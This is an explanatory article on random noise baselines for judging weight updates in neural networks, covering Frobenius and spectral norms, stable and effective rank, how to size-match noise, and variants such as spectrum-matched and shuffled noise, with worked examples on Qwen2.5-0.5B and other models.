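# Random baselines for measuring what a training update changes inside a neural network

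## What a random baseline is and why a measured change needs one

A random baseline is a reference value for judging how much a neural network has changed. Researchers who train a network further, or edit its weights directly, often summarize the change with a single number, such as how far the weights moved or how many independent directions they moved in. To get the baseline, they replace the real change with a random one of the same size and compute the number again. Only the difference between the two values needs an explanation other than the size of the change.

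A neural network applies a series of operations to vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights, most of which are stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by its matrix W and outputs the result Wx, usually after applying another fixed operation. The vectors computed in this process are called activations. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

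Fine-tuning takes a pretrained network, one that has already gone through its main training, and trains it further on new data, in many small steps that each shift the weights slightly. Direct editing skips those steps: a researcher works out a change to one or a few matrices by formula, perhaps to alter a single fact that a language model reproduces, and adds it. Either way there is a matrix before and a matrix after, and the update is the difference between them:

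ΔW = W_after − W_before

For a given input x, the layer's output moves from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. (Deeper in the network x moves as well, because the earlier layers have changed too.)

### Norms and ranks

A 2×2 matrix turns the circle of all input vectors of length 1 into an ellipse. The matrix's singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, and the largest is σ₁. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches vectors along one input direction when it maps them to the corresponding output direction. A larger matrix has as many singular values as it has rows or columns, whichever is fewer.

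An update A with rows (4, 0) and (0, 3) stretches horizontal inputs fourfold and vertical ones threefold, so its singular values are 4 and 3. A second update, B, has 2.5 in all four entries. It makes an input along the diagonal (1, 1) five times as long and sends an input along (1, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 5 and 0. B changes every weight in the matrix but acts along only one direction.

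The Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It is √(16 + 9) = 5 for A and √(4 × 6.25) = 5 for B, so the two updates have the same size by this norm. The square of the Frobenius norm is the update's energy. A has 16/25, or 64%, of its energy in its first direction, while B has all of its energy there. The spectral norm is σ₁, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, and it is 4 for A and 5 for B.

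Rank, in the textbook sense, is the number of singular values above zero. That is 2 for A and 1 for B. On real updates it is nearly useless, because, as Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, points out, they are full rank in the strict sense. Researchers turn to softer versions instead:

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that reach some fraction of the largest, for example 1%.
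- Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. A has stable rank 25/16 = 1.56, and B has 25/25 = 1.
- Effective rank starts from each singular value's share q of their sum, takes the entropy −Σ q log q of those shares, and then the exponential of the entropy. The shares for A are 4/7 and 3/7, the entropy is 0.683, and the effective rank is 1.98. For B it is 1.

A third update, C, with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), shows how far these can drift apart on one matrix.

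| Update | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Threshold count (1%) | Effective rank | Stable rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4, 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.56 |
| B | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10, 1 | 10.05 | 10 | 2 | 1.36 | 1.01 |

C uses both of its directions by the threshold count, but barely more than one by stable rank. Both figures are correct, because a weak direction counts as much as a strong one in the threshold count, while stable rank depends mostly on how far the strongest direction outweighs the rest. To compare matrices of different shapes, researchers usually divide each rank by its largest possible value, so that 1 means "all directions".

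### The procedure

The comparison itself takes five steps.

1. Choose a measure.
2. Compute it on the real update, or on the network that contains the real update.
3. Draw a matrix G of the same shape as ΔW, with independent entries from a Gaussian distribution, and rescale it to the real update's Frobenius norm: N = G × ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖G‖_F. This N is norm-matched noise.
4. Put N where ΔW stood and compute the measure again. Repeat with fresh draws of G.
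5. Report the real value next to the average and the spread of the random ones.

The value from step 4 is a null baseline, the measure's value when a change that lacks the property being tested replaces the real update. Here, that property is any structure beyond shape and size.

Suppose the first draw of G for update B above has rows (1, 2) and (−2, 0). Its Frobenius norm is 3, so the rescaling factor is 5/3, and N has rows (1.67, 3.33) and (−3.33, 0). The stable rank of N is 1.37, compared with 1 for B. A second draw could easily give 1.1 or 1.8, so one draw of a 2×2 matrix is too few for a reliable comparison. The stable rank varies much less between draws when the matrices have hundreds of rows.

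The rescaling in step 3 matters more for some measures than for others. Doubling every entry of an update doubles both norms but leaves the threshold count, the stable rank and the effective rank unchanged, so those three depend only on the shape of G. Rescaling makes a large difference to anything computed on the changed network, W + ΔW, such as its activations or accuracy. Matching the Frobenius norm rather than another norm is also a choice.

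### A case: Qwen2.5-0.5B

Altaf's example shows what goes wrong without the last three steps. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with about half a billion weights, on 10,000 examples of instructions with answers, going through the data three times. The training updated all 168 matrices in the model's attention and MLP blocks, the two kinds of block that alternate through it. On average, 97.3% of the singular values of each matrix's update were at least 1% as large as the largest.

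The fine-tuning update's threshold count, 97% of the available directions, mostly reflects the measure, because nearly any large matrix without exact redundancies would give a similar figure. For a baseline, Altaf took the difference between two fresh random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise with the right shapes. Its threshold count was 99.6%, so the update is about 2% below noise. Without that baseline, the 97% suggests that training changed everything a little, which Altaf admits concluding at first.

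Stable rank, computed from the same singular values, distinguishes the update from noise. As a share of the maximum, it is 0.097 for the update and 0.436 for noise, a factor of 4.5. The strongest direction of the update holds 4.2% of its energy on average, compared with 0.6% for the noise. Like C in the table, the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The tail is long enough to make the threshold count high, so that count alone might suggest that the update is more or less noise.

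It may seem odd that noise reaches only 0.436, since a Gaussian matrix has no preferred direction. The reason is that even a random matrix stretches some inputs more than others. If the entries of an m × n matrix are independent with variance 1, its energy is about mn and its largest singular value is about √m + √n, which gives a stable rank of roughly

mn / (√m + √n)²

For a square matrix this is 0.25 of the maximum. For the 4864 × 896 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B it is 0.49, and Altaf's random initialisations matched the prediction to within 0.01 for every shape in the model. Comparing 0.097 with the maximum of 1 would therefore suggest that the update is more than ten times as concentrated as a random matrix, when the correct figure is 4.5 times. The baseline corrects the threshold count in one direction and stable rank in the other, and I know of no simpler way to find the correction for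 an arbitrary measure.

### The hypothesis under test

The procedure tests the null hypothesis that the value of the measure depends only on the size of the update and the shape of the matrix. If that is true, the value for the real update should fall among the values from the random draws.

In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for satellite images and measured the overlap between the 32 strongest singular directions of each weight matrix before and after, where 1 means that the directions span the same space. They also recorded the relative weight change, ‖ΔW‖_F divided by the Frobenius norm of the pretrained matrix. For one model fine-tuned to map crops, the relative change in the attention matrices was 0.905 and the overlap fell to 0.239. Random updates of the same norm left the leading directions far more intact than fine-tuning did, so the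 size of the update alone does not account for the loss. Size was a plausible explanation because an update nearly as large as the weights themselves might be expected to disturb those directions, and the two measures do correlate across the models.

Rejecting the hypothesis in this way implies that the update has some structure that noise lacks and that the measure responds to. It does not show where the structure came from, whether the network's behaviour depends on it, or whether the content of the training data contributed to it. Altaf calls beating the noise baseline "necessary but not sufficient", and gives an example. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, another small language model, had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, so the two do not share their initial weights. Their difference is not an update from any training run, yet its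 stable rank was 0.077, against 0.336 for noise. After the true parent checkpoint was found, Altaf measured almost the same stable rank, 0.080, for the real update.

A value close to noise does not by itself show that an edit is random. Every rank measure depends only on the singular values, so an edit with carefully chosen directions would look like noise on all of them if its singular values resembled those of noise. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B case, the threshold count does reject the noise hypothesis, because Altaf's 95% intervals for the gap exclude zero on every measure. The two measures give gaps of different sizes, which is a good reason to report both values and not only whether the hypothesis was rejected.

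### Where the comparison comes from

The idea of a random baseline is older than modern neural networks. In factor analysis, a statistician looks for a few hidden factors behind many correlated variables and has to decide how many to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps every factor whose eigenvalue (here, a measure of how much variance it explains) exceeds 1. The psychologist John L. Horn argued in 1965 that this rule keeps too many factors because sampling error inflates the leading eigenvalues. His method, parallel analysis, generates random data of the same dimensions and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those of the random data.

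Later researchers used random matrix theory to calculate the noise values without simulation. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of singular values for a large matrix with independent random entries, including where the largest one should fall. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) modelled trained weight matrices as noise plus signal and compared them with this law. In small or old networks such as LeNet5, the law fitted most of the spectrum, with a few large values above the range it predicts. In nearly all the large modern networks they examined, it fitted poorly, and no clear boundary separated signal from noise. The stable rank of those networks' matrices had fallen while the ordinary rank stayed full, much as in the Qwen2.5-0.5B update. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) reported that much of the bulk of trained spectra still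 follows random-matrix statistics.

This work concerned whole weight matrices, which start out as random numbers and may well retain some of that initial noise. A fine-tuning update starts from zero, so it has no initial noise to retain, and random noise serves only as a baseline for comparison.

Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023), in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, were among the first to compare training updates with a random baseline. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model, on language-understanding tasks and plotted the singular values of the updates during training alongside those of the pretrained weights and a Marchenko–Pastur curve. The updates had a much lower effective rank than the pretrained weights. They wanted to reduce storage, and compressing the updates cut it from 1.36 GB to 84 MB per task while the average score fell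 only from 89.4 to 89.2.

A year later, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) formed nearly the opposite impression in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. In the 4096 × 4096 attention matrix they show in detail, it took more than 1,500 directions to capture 90% of the update's energy, and the update's spectrum resembled that of the pretrained matrix apart from scale. They saw "nothing extraordinary" in the spectra of full fine-tuning, because adding weak Gaussian noise to a matrix produces similar spectra.

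Their simulation is weak support for that remark. It uses no pretrained weights, only a Gaussian matrix added to another Gaussian matrix after being scaled down to a tenth. The sum is also Gaussian, with entries about 0.5% larger in typical size, so the two spectra were bound to be nearly the same. Resembling pretrained weights is also different from resembling noise. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the pretrained matrices have a stable rank of 0.178, well under half the noise value. The two studies also differ in model, task and amount of training, and any of these could explain part of the disagreement. But the choice of measure alone could produce much of it, as Altaf found by computing the baseline separately for each measure on the same updates.

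## What it means for a random change to be the same size

The norm-matched noise from the previous section has the same Frobenius norm as the real update. This is one of several definitions of "the same size", and under another the noise can be several times larger than the update. A researcher has to choose which norm to match, and whether to match it for each matrix or only once for the whole network.

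### Frobenius norm or spectral norm

These two norms measure different effects on an input. Suppose the input has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction. The squared length of ΔWx then averages ‖ΔW‖_F² / n, where n is the number of entries in x. For the updates A and B above, which both have a Frobenius norm of 5, the average is 25/2 = 12.5. The largest squared output is σ₁², which is 16 for A and 25 for B. Equal Frobenius norms therefore mean an equal average effect on inputs with no preferred direction, and equal spectral norms mean an equal worst case. (Inputs inside a trained network do have preferred directions, and a later section deals with them.)

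Stable rank, the ratio of the two squared norms, gives the conversion. If the noise N already has the update's Frobenius norm, matching the spectral norm instead requires multiplying N by

c = √( stable rank of N / stable rank of ΔW )

The query matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B's attention blocks are 896 × 896, so their stable rank can be at most 896. Altaf found that the stable rank of the fine-tuning update averaged 0.032 of that maximum, or about 29, while that of noise averaged 0.252, or about 226. If both matrices have a Frobenius norm of 1, the update's spectral norm is 1/√29 ≈ 0.19 and the noise's is 1/√226 ≈ 0.067. To match the update's spectral norm, the noise has to be scaled up by a factor of about 2.8, which gives it nearly eight times the update's energy.

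The factor depends on the type of matrix. The stable ranks in the table below are Altaf's averages over the model's 24 layers, as shares of the maximum. The last column is calculated from them. Individual layers will differ from these averages.

| Matrix | Shape | Stable rank, update | Stable rank, noise | Factor c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | 896 × 896 | 0.032 | 0.252 | 2.8 |
| Key | 128 × 896 | 0.064 | 0.536 | 2.9 |
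| Value | 128 × 896 | 0.251 | 0.535 | 1.5 |
| Attention output | 896 × 896 | 0.057 | 0.251 | 2.1 |
| MLP gate | 4864 × 896 | 0.064 | 0.492 | 2.8 |
| MLP up | 4864 × 896 | 0.072 | 0.492 | 2.6 |
| MLP down | 896 × 4864 | 0.139 | 0.493 | 1.9 |

The factor that converts one way of matching size into the other varies, even within one model. Across the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured, the factors implied by the averages range from 1.2 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) to 3.0 (SmolLM2-360M).

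Spectral matching gives larger noise to a more concentrated update. This matters when a researcher compares two updates by how much more harm the noise does than the update itself. Suppose both updates have the same Frobenius norm and do the same harm, but one is more concentrated. Its spectral-norm baseline will contain more noise and probably do more damage, so that update will look gentler than the other. Frobenius matching avoids this, but the strongest direction of its noise matrix is much weaker than the update's. Spectrum-matched noise has the same singular values as the update, so it matches both norms, but it also shares more of the update's structure, which the next section discusses.

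### Size relative to the weights

Altaf, like Turkoglu and colleagues, reports the relative weight change, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F. Within a single matrix, matching this ratio is the same as matching the norm ‖ΔW‖_F, because the real update and the noise are both added to the same W.

Someone who sets the noise level without a particular update to match has to choose the ratio, say 5% for every matrix. In Altaf's measurements, the update from base to instruction-tuned model was 1.2% as large as the weights for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 12.7% for Qwen3-0.6B. Noise at 5% would be about four times too large for the first and less than half the right size for the second. For three Qwen models with extensive further training on code or mathematics, the ratio was between 89% and 156%.

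When an update is large relative to the weights W, replacing it with noise of the same norm can produce a matrix that is mostly noise. An update that cancelled the weights, ΔW = −W, would have a ratio of update norm to weight norm of 1 and leave a matrix of zeros. Noise with the same ratio is nearly perpendicular to W when the matrix is large, so their squared norms add, and the sum has about 1.41 times the norm of W. Turkoglu and colleagues measured an average ratio of 1.33 in the attention matrices of CROMA, an Earth-observation model, after fine-tuning it to classify crops pixel by pixel. If noise of that size replaced the update, the pretrained weights would supply only about 36% of the resulting matrix's squared norm, which would make the baseline easy to beat.

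### One matrix, one layer or the whole network

To match per matrix, a researcher rescales the noise for each matrix l separately, by its own factor ‖ΔW_l‖_F / ‖G_l‖_F, as in the procedure above. To match over the whole network, the researcher treats all the matrices as one long list of numbers and computes a single factor:

N_l = G_l × √(Σ ‖ΔW_k‖_F²) / √(Σ ‖G_k‖_F²)

Both sums run over every matrix k. Whole-network matching fixes only the total energy. The entries of the G matrices all have the same variance, so each matrix receives energy roughly in proportion to its number of entries, regardless of how the real update distributed its energy.

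An 896 × 896 matrix has 802,816 entries and a 4864 × 896 matrix has 4,358,144. If a network consisted of these two, the smaller one would get 16% of the noise energy. If training had divided the update's energy equally between them, the noise would have about a third of the update's energy in the smaller matrix and 1.7 times the update's energy in the larger.

In a full layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the three MLP matrices hold 88% of the entries that Altaf's fine-tuning changed, and the key and value matrices hold less than 1% each. Noise spread over the whole network therefore mainly perturbs the MLPs in this model, even if the training mostly changed attention. If a researcher edits a single query matrix directly, noise spread over all 168 matrices would put only about 0.2% of its energy in that matrix.

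Matching per layer is an intermediate option that uses one scaling factor for all the matrices in a layer. It preserves the amount of change in each layer but not how that change is divided among the layer's matrices, so the MLP would still get 88% of the noise in every layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Per-matrix matching tests whether the arrangement of the change inside the matrices matters, given how much each matrix changed. Whole-network matching also tests whether the division of the change among matrices matters, so running both can separate the two effects. If a measure differs clearly from the whole-network baseline but not from the per-matrix one, the division alone can account for the difference. Altaf matched per matrix when adding noise to Qwen3-0.6B, with a separate random draw for each matrix, so a different division of the change among those matrices cannot explain the results of that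 test.

### The rescaling objection

All of these definitions assume that a change of a given size means the same thing wherever it occurs. A network with two weights shows that it need not. Let the network compute

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁ · x)

The max operation, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying w₁ by any positive number and dividing w₂ by the same number leaves f unchanged. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same function, with f(1) = 1.

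Adding 0.1 to each weight changes the first network to (1.1, 1.1), with an output of 1.21, and the second to (10.1, 0.2), with an output of 2.02. The perturbation has a length of about 0.14 in both cases, but it moves the output by 0.21 in the first network and 1.02 in the second. Nearly all of the second change comes from w₂, which doubles and multiplies a signal ten times stronger than in the first network. With a larger rescaling factor, the same perturbation could move the output arbitrarily far.

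Dividing by the overall size of the weights makes the mismatch worse. The perturbation is 10% of the length of (1, 1) but only 1.4% of the length of (10, 0.1), where it has the larger effect.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this symmetry to criticize the popular idea that some networks do better on new data because they lie in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss (the error that training minimizes). The paper showed that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make such a region look arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

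Language models have similar symmetries. In the MLP blocks of the Qwen models, multiplying a row of the up matrix by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of the down matrix by the same number doesn't change the output. The same rescaling works with the value and attention output matrices. Training therefore ends at one of many equivalent sets of weights.

How much this undermines a random baseline depends on whether the noise matches the update's size in each matrix or only across the whole network. Suppose fine-tuning moves the first network from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), an update of (0.1, 0.1). If we multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the second by 10, both before and after fine-tuning, the network moves from (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11), and the update becomes (1, 0.01). Each "matrix" here is a single number, so per-matrix noise has the same magnitudes as the update. If both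 signs are positive, the output is 1.21 in either version. Whole-network noise only has to match the update's total length, which is about 1 in the rescaled network. Split evenly between the two weights, with both signs positive, it adds 0.71 to each and raises the output to 8.6, whereas the same procedure gives 1.21 in the original network.

Per-matrix matching is therefore unaffected by rescaling a whole matrix by one factor, provided the networks before and after training are rescaled together. (Fine-tuning that started from (10, 0.1) would follow a different path, because the gradients would also differ.) But each hidden unit of a real network can have its own factor, so that some rows of a matrix grow and others shrink, while the Gaussian noise still has the same typical size in every row.

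### Filter normalisation

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed a finer scaling in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They wanted to plot how the loss changes in a random direction away from a trained network, and to compare these plots between networks. They draw Gaussian noise and rescale it one filter at a time, so that each filter's noise has the same norm as its weights. In an ordinary weight matrix, a filter is a row, which holds all the incoming weights of one unit. Multiplying the rescaled noise by 0.1 then changes each unit's incoming weights by 10% of their norm.

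This fixes the problem for the two-weight network. A 10% step takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11), and the output is 1.21 both times.

Filter normalisation is only a partial fix when there is more than one hidden unit. Suppose two hidden units both receive an input of 1, with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 1), so the output is 2. Rescaling only the first unit can change the incoming weights to (10, 1) and the outgoing weights to (0.1, 1) while keeping the output at 2. The two outgoing weights are in the same row and share one noise scale, which is far too large for the weight of 0.1. If the noise is positive and equal within each row, a 10% filter-normalised step raises the output to 2.42 in the original network and 3.06 in the rescaled one. Adding 0.1 to every weight instead gives 2.42 and 3.23, so filter normalisation removes only about a fifth of the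 discrepancy in this example.

Filter normalisation scales the noise to W, not to ΔW. It works well for measuring how sensitive a network is to a given percentage change in every unit, and for comparing that sensitivity between networks. It is less suitable as a null baseline for a particular update, because it ignores how much the update changed each unit's weights. Scaling each row of the noise to the same row of ΔW would keep that information.

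### Scaling to the variance at initialisation

Another convention scales the random change to the network's random initial weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training a small disturbance sends a network to a different solution. They copied a partly trained network, added noise to one copy and trained both to the end on the same data in the same order. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of weights.

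To avoid affecting some layers disproportionately, Kwok and colleagues scale their Gaussian noise by a common rule for initialising ReLU networks, in which a weight in a layer with n inputs has variance 2/n. Each output of a layer is a sum over its n inputs, so the smaller variance in wide layers keeps the outputs at a similar scale.

Giving each entry variance 2/n, where n is the matrix's number of inputs, divides energy between matrices differently than giving every entry the same variance. An m × n matrix has mn entries, so its expected energy under the 2/n rule is 2m, which depends only on the number of outputs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a query matrix and an MLP down matrix both have 896 outputs, so this rule would give them equal energy. With equal variance, the query matrix would get 16% of their combined energy. The two rules divide energy the same way between a query matrix and an MLP gate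 matrix, because these have the same number of inputs.

Kwok and colleagues then rescaled the whole perturbation to a chosen fraction of the network's size at initialisation. A magnitude of 0.01 means about 1% of that size at any point in training, so the noise is comparable across a training run even if the weights have grown. They did not perturb biases or normalisation weights in the main experiments. These start at constant values and so have no variance to match.

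They compared this Gaussian noise with a perturbation of the same total size along the gradient from one batch of training examples. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, gradient perturbations of just 0.01% led to large barriers at the start of training. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% had a measurable effect. The networks were more stable against Gaussian noise than against gradient perturbations of equal size, although both produced high barriers at the very start.

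That comparison matches only the total size of the two changes. The gradient perturbation is spread across layers in its own proportions, while the initialisation rule sets how much Gaussian noise each layer receives. Some of the difference in stability could therefore come from how much each layer changed, and some from the direction of the change within each layer. Rescaling the gradient perturbation to match the size of the noise in each layer would help separate these two effects.

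Scaling noise to the initial variance does not resolve the rescaling objection in general. The rule depends on the network's shape, not its current weights, so networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) would receive the same noise but respond very differently. It works as a convention for networks that began with the same initialisation rule, which is how Kwok and colleagues used it for networks they trained from scratch. It is harder to justify for pretrained models, because long training may have changed the relative scale of the layers.

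### Architecture-aware norms

A third answer is to use a different norm for each kind of component. The modular norm, which Large and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training, combines such norms according to the structure of the network. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) applied the idea to random perturbations.

RandOpt, a method by Gan and Isola, adds noise to a pretrained language model many times over, tests each noisy copy on a small set of problems and takes a vote among the best copies. The original version uses one noise scale for every weight in the model. Yoshihara and Hamade instead gave the noise in each component p the size

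R × (m_p / m_total) / ρ_p

R sets the overall size. The size of a component's noise is its spectral norm if the component is an ordinary weight matrix, the length of its longest row if it is the embedding table, which turns words into vectors, and its largest absolute entry if it is a vector. The "mass" m_p is fixed in advance. It is 1 each for the embedding table and the output head, which turns the last activations into word predictions, 1/2 for all attention matrices together, 1/2 for all MLP matrices together, and 1/10 each for the normalisation weights and any remaining parts. The correction ρ_p reduces the noise where measurements with 64 prompts suggest that a component has an unusually strong influence on later activations. It can at most halve or double the noise.

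In a model with the layer shapes of Qwen2.5-0.5B and separately stored matrices, the division before the correction gives a query matrix a quarter of its layer's attention mass and an MLP gate matrix a third of its layer's MLP mass, so their spectral norms are in the ratio 3 to 4. Converting these norms to energy with the stable-rank values for noise gives the query matrix 22% of the pair's total, compared with 16% under a single noise scale.

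In a test on arithmetic puzzles with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method reached 37.8% accuracy and a variant with Frobenius norms reached 34.4%, compared with 12.4% for the model without noise. For Gaussian matrices of a given shape, the ratio between the two norms is almost fixed, so switching norms changes how much noise each matrix gets but not the directions of the noise. The 3.4-point difference is therefore evidence that the amounts matter. It is only indirect evidence about baselines, because the test measured the accuracy of the best noisy copies after a vote, and noise that is good for finding useful variants of a model is not necessarily the fairest comparison for an update.

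This scheme also doesn't fully solve the rescaling problem, because most of the scale comes from the fixed masses, and a correction limited to a factor of two cannot offset a tenfold rescaling. In the two-weight example, even a correction that doubled the noise on w₁ and halved it on w₂ would give 10.2 × 0.15 = 1.53 for the rescaled network, which is better than 2.02 but still well above 1.21.

For models from other families, Yoshihara and Hamade chose the value of R at which their noise changed next-word predictions and internal activations about as much as RandOpt's standard noise did. This makes the overall size independent of any weight norm. A researcher could similarly match changes by how much capability is lost, as a later section explains. Yoshihara and Hamade chose 0.32 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.64 for both Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. They tried no value above 0.64, so the best match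 for those last two models may be higher.

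## Which properties of the update the noise should share

The noise should lack the property being tested and share as many of the update's other properties as possible, because a null baseline comes from a change that lacks only the tested property. Gaussian noise of the right size shares only the update's shape and norm, while other kinds of noise also keep its rank, its singular values or its individual entries.

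| Noise | What it keeps from the update | What it leaves random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | Shape and Frobenius norm | Everything else |
| Same rank | Shape, norm and rank | Directions, and how the energy divides among them |
| Spectrum-matched | All singular values | Singular directions |
| Shuffled entries | The set of entries | Their positions |
| Flipped signs | Size and position of every entry | Their signs |
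| Random columns of similar norm | Number of changed columns and size of each change | Which columns change |

The table lists the kinds of noise roughly from loosest to tightest. The order is exact only for the first three, because shuffling entries or flipping signs usually changes the singular values.

### Gaussian noise and noise of the same rank

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), a paper on combining models by adding and subtracting their updates, used the norm-matched Gaussian noise described in earlier sections. It drew a Gaussian vector for each layer, scaled it to the size of that layer's update and used it in place of the real update. A difference between an update and this noise shows only that the update has some structure. In large matrices, the exact distribution of the noise entries makes little difference. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf measured a noise stable rank of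 0.436 when the noise was the difference between two random initialisations and 0.434 when it was Gaussian.

Gaussian noise is a poor choice when the training method itself restricts the update. LoRA fine-tunes a weight matrix W by training two thin matrices of shapes m × r and r × n and adding their product to W, so the update has rank at most r. With r = 16, its stable rank is also at most 16, whereas an 896 × 896 Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about 226. The stable rank of every such update is therefore at least 14 times lower than the baseline's, whatever the training data.

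Noise of the same rank removes this built-in difference:

1. Draw two Gaussian matrices, P of shape m × r and Q of shape r × n.
2. Multiply them to get PQ, which has rank r.
3. Rescale the product to the update's Frobenius norm.

For r = 16 and an 896 × 896 matrix, this noise should have a stable rank between 11 and 12, according to random matrix theory. A LoRA update with a stable rank of 4 would be about three times as concentrated as this noise and 56 times as concentrated as full-rank noise. The rank limit explains all of the 56-fold difference except the factor of three. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) used low-rank noise as a control for edits to language models.

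### Spectrum-matched noise

Any update can be written as ΔW = USVᵀ. The columns of V are its input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and S has the singular values on its diagonal. Spectrum-matched noise keeps S and replaces the other two:

1. Compute U, S and V.
2. Draw Gaussian matrices with the shapes of U and V, and adjust their columns to be perpendicular and of length 1. Call the results U′ and V′.
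3. Multiply to get N = U′SV′ᵀ.

Update A from the first section has rows (4, 0) and (0, 3). Rotating its output directions by 45° gives a matrix with rows (2.83, −2.12) and (2.83, 2.12). This matrix still stretches a horizontal input fourfold but sends it along the diagonal. A full draw would rotate the input directions too. The singular values remain 4 and 3, so the norms and all rank measures stay the same and no rescaling is necessary.

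If the real update affects the network differently from a randomly rotated copy with the same spectrum, the cause must be how the update's directions line up with the existing weights, with typical inputs or with the other layers. Comparing the rotated copy with Gaussian noise shows what the spectrum contributes. Rotated updates seem to be rare in published work, but Altaf added both a rotated update and Gaussian noise to Qwen3-0.6B and found that they damaged its accuracy about equally, so the shape of the spectrum cannot explain why the real update does no such damage.

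A researcher can also replace U alone. Since U′ does not change lengths, U′SVᵀx is as long as ΔWx for every input x. This noise keeps the size of the change in the layer's output and randomises only its direction, so it is a good test of whether later layers respond to that direction.

### Shuffled entries and flipped signs

Shuffling an update randomly permutes its entries across the whole matrix. Sign flipping multiplies each entry by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both methods preserve the Frobenius norm and the number of zeros. Sign flipping also preserves the norm of every row and column.

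Shuffling entries and flipping signs together is safer than doing either alone, because each can leave an update's singular values unchanged. Shuffling does nothing to update B, which has 2.5 in all four places. Flipping B's signs at random leaves it with one nonzero singular value of 5 half the time, and otherwise gives it two of 3.54, which raises its stable rank from 1 to 2. Flipping signs never changes A's singular values, but two out of three shuffles put the 4 and the 3 in the same row or column, which leaves one nonzero singular value of 5.

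In a large matrix, a shuffled update usually has nearly the same singular values as Gaussian noise, unless a few of its entries are huge. If one entry contains half of the energy, the largest singular value is at least that entry's magnitude, so the stable rank can't exceed 2 in any shuffle. Comparing shuffled with Gaussian noise therefore shows how much of an update's concentration comes from a few large entries.

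In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) shuffled entries and flipped signs together. Honarvar trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and recorded its weights every five steps. In the resulting updates, 50 directions in weight space held 44% of the energy. Movement along those directions alone predicted most of the change in the reconstructed images, with an R² of 0.912 on test images, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant.

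Honarvar's first control rearranged the weight changes across the whole network, using the same permutation and signs for every update. This preserved each update's norm and its relation to the others over time. But it also moved change between layers, and some of it into an image-classification output that has no effect on the reconstruction. A second control left that output alone and shuffled only within each tensor (a matrix or other array of weights). This improves on the first control in the same way that per-matrix matching improves on whole-network matching. With this control, R² fell to −0.909 on average and was negative in all 15 draws. The prediction therefore depends on which weights within a tensor move together, not only on how far each tensor moves.

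Earlier studies shuffled weights rather than updates. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled the weights of partly trained image classifiers, within layers or within filters, to test whether only their distribution mattered. Exchanging only weights of the same sign did less harm than a free shuffle within filters, but it also moved the weights a shorter distance, which may explain some of the benefit. Shuffling an update avoids this problem because it preserves the update's norm.

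*The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) shuffled the initial weights of recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which feed their own activations back in as inputs, and kept the learned change as it was. This preserves the statistics of both the initial weights and the learned change but removes any correlation between them, so it tests whether the change works only with the particular weights it started from.

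### Random columns of similar norm

Some edits change only a few columns of a weight matrix W. The layer multiplies column i of W by the input xᵢ and adds the result to its output. Targeting particular columns implies that the choice of columns matters, so the natural control is to edit other columns like them.

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, estimated how each column of a language model's matrices affects the probabilities of output words, including its effect through later layers. For a given concept they ranked the columns by this estimate and edited the top 0.05% to 5%, in order to remove an answer, promote one or exchange one for another. They tested this on 21 models and ten concepts. Their control has three steps:

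1. Replace each edited column with a different one from the same matrix, whose position in a ranking by norm is within 5% of the original's.
2. Change the new columns along a random direction instead of the one computed for the concept.
3. Rescale so that the change to each column, and the total, has the same norm as in the real edit. Discard the case if the mismatch exceeds 2.5%.

An edit counted as successful if the answer changed as intended, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly before. The success rate averaged 30.8% for the real edits and 3.1% for the control. For edits to the attention and MLP matrices together, it was 49.5% against 3.3%.

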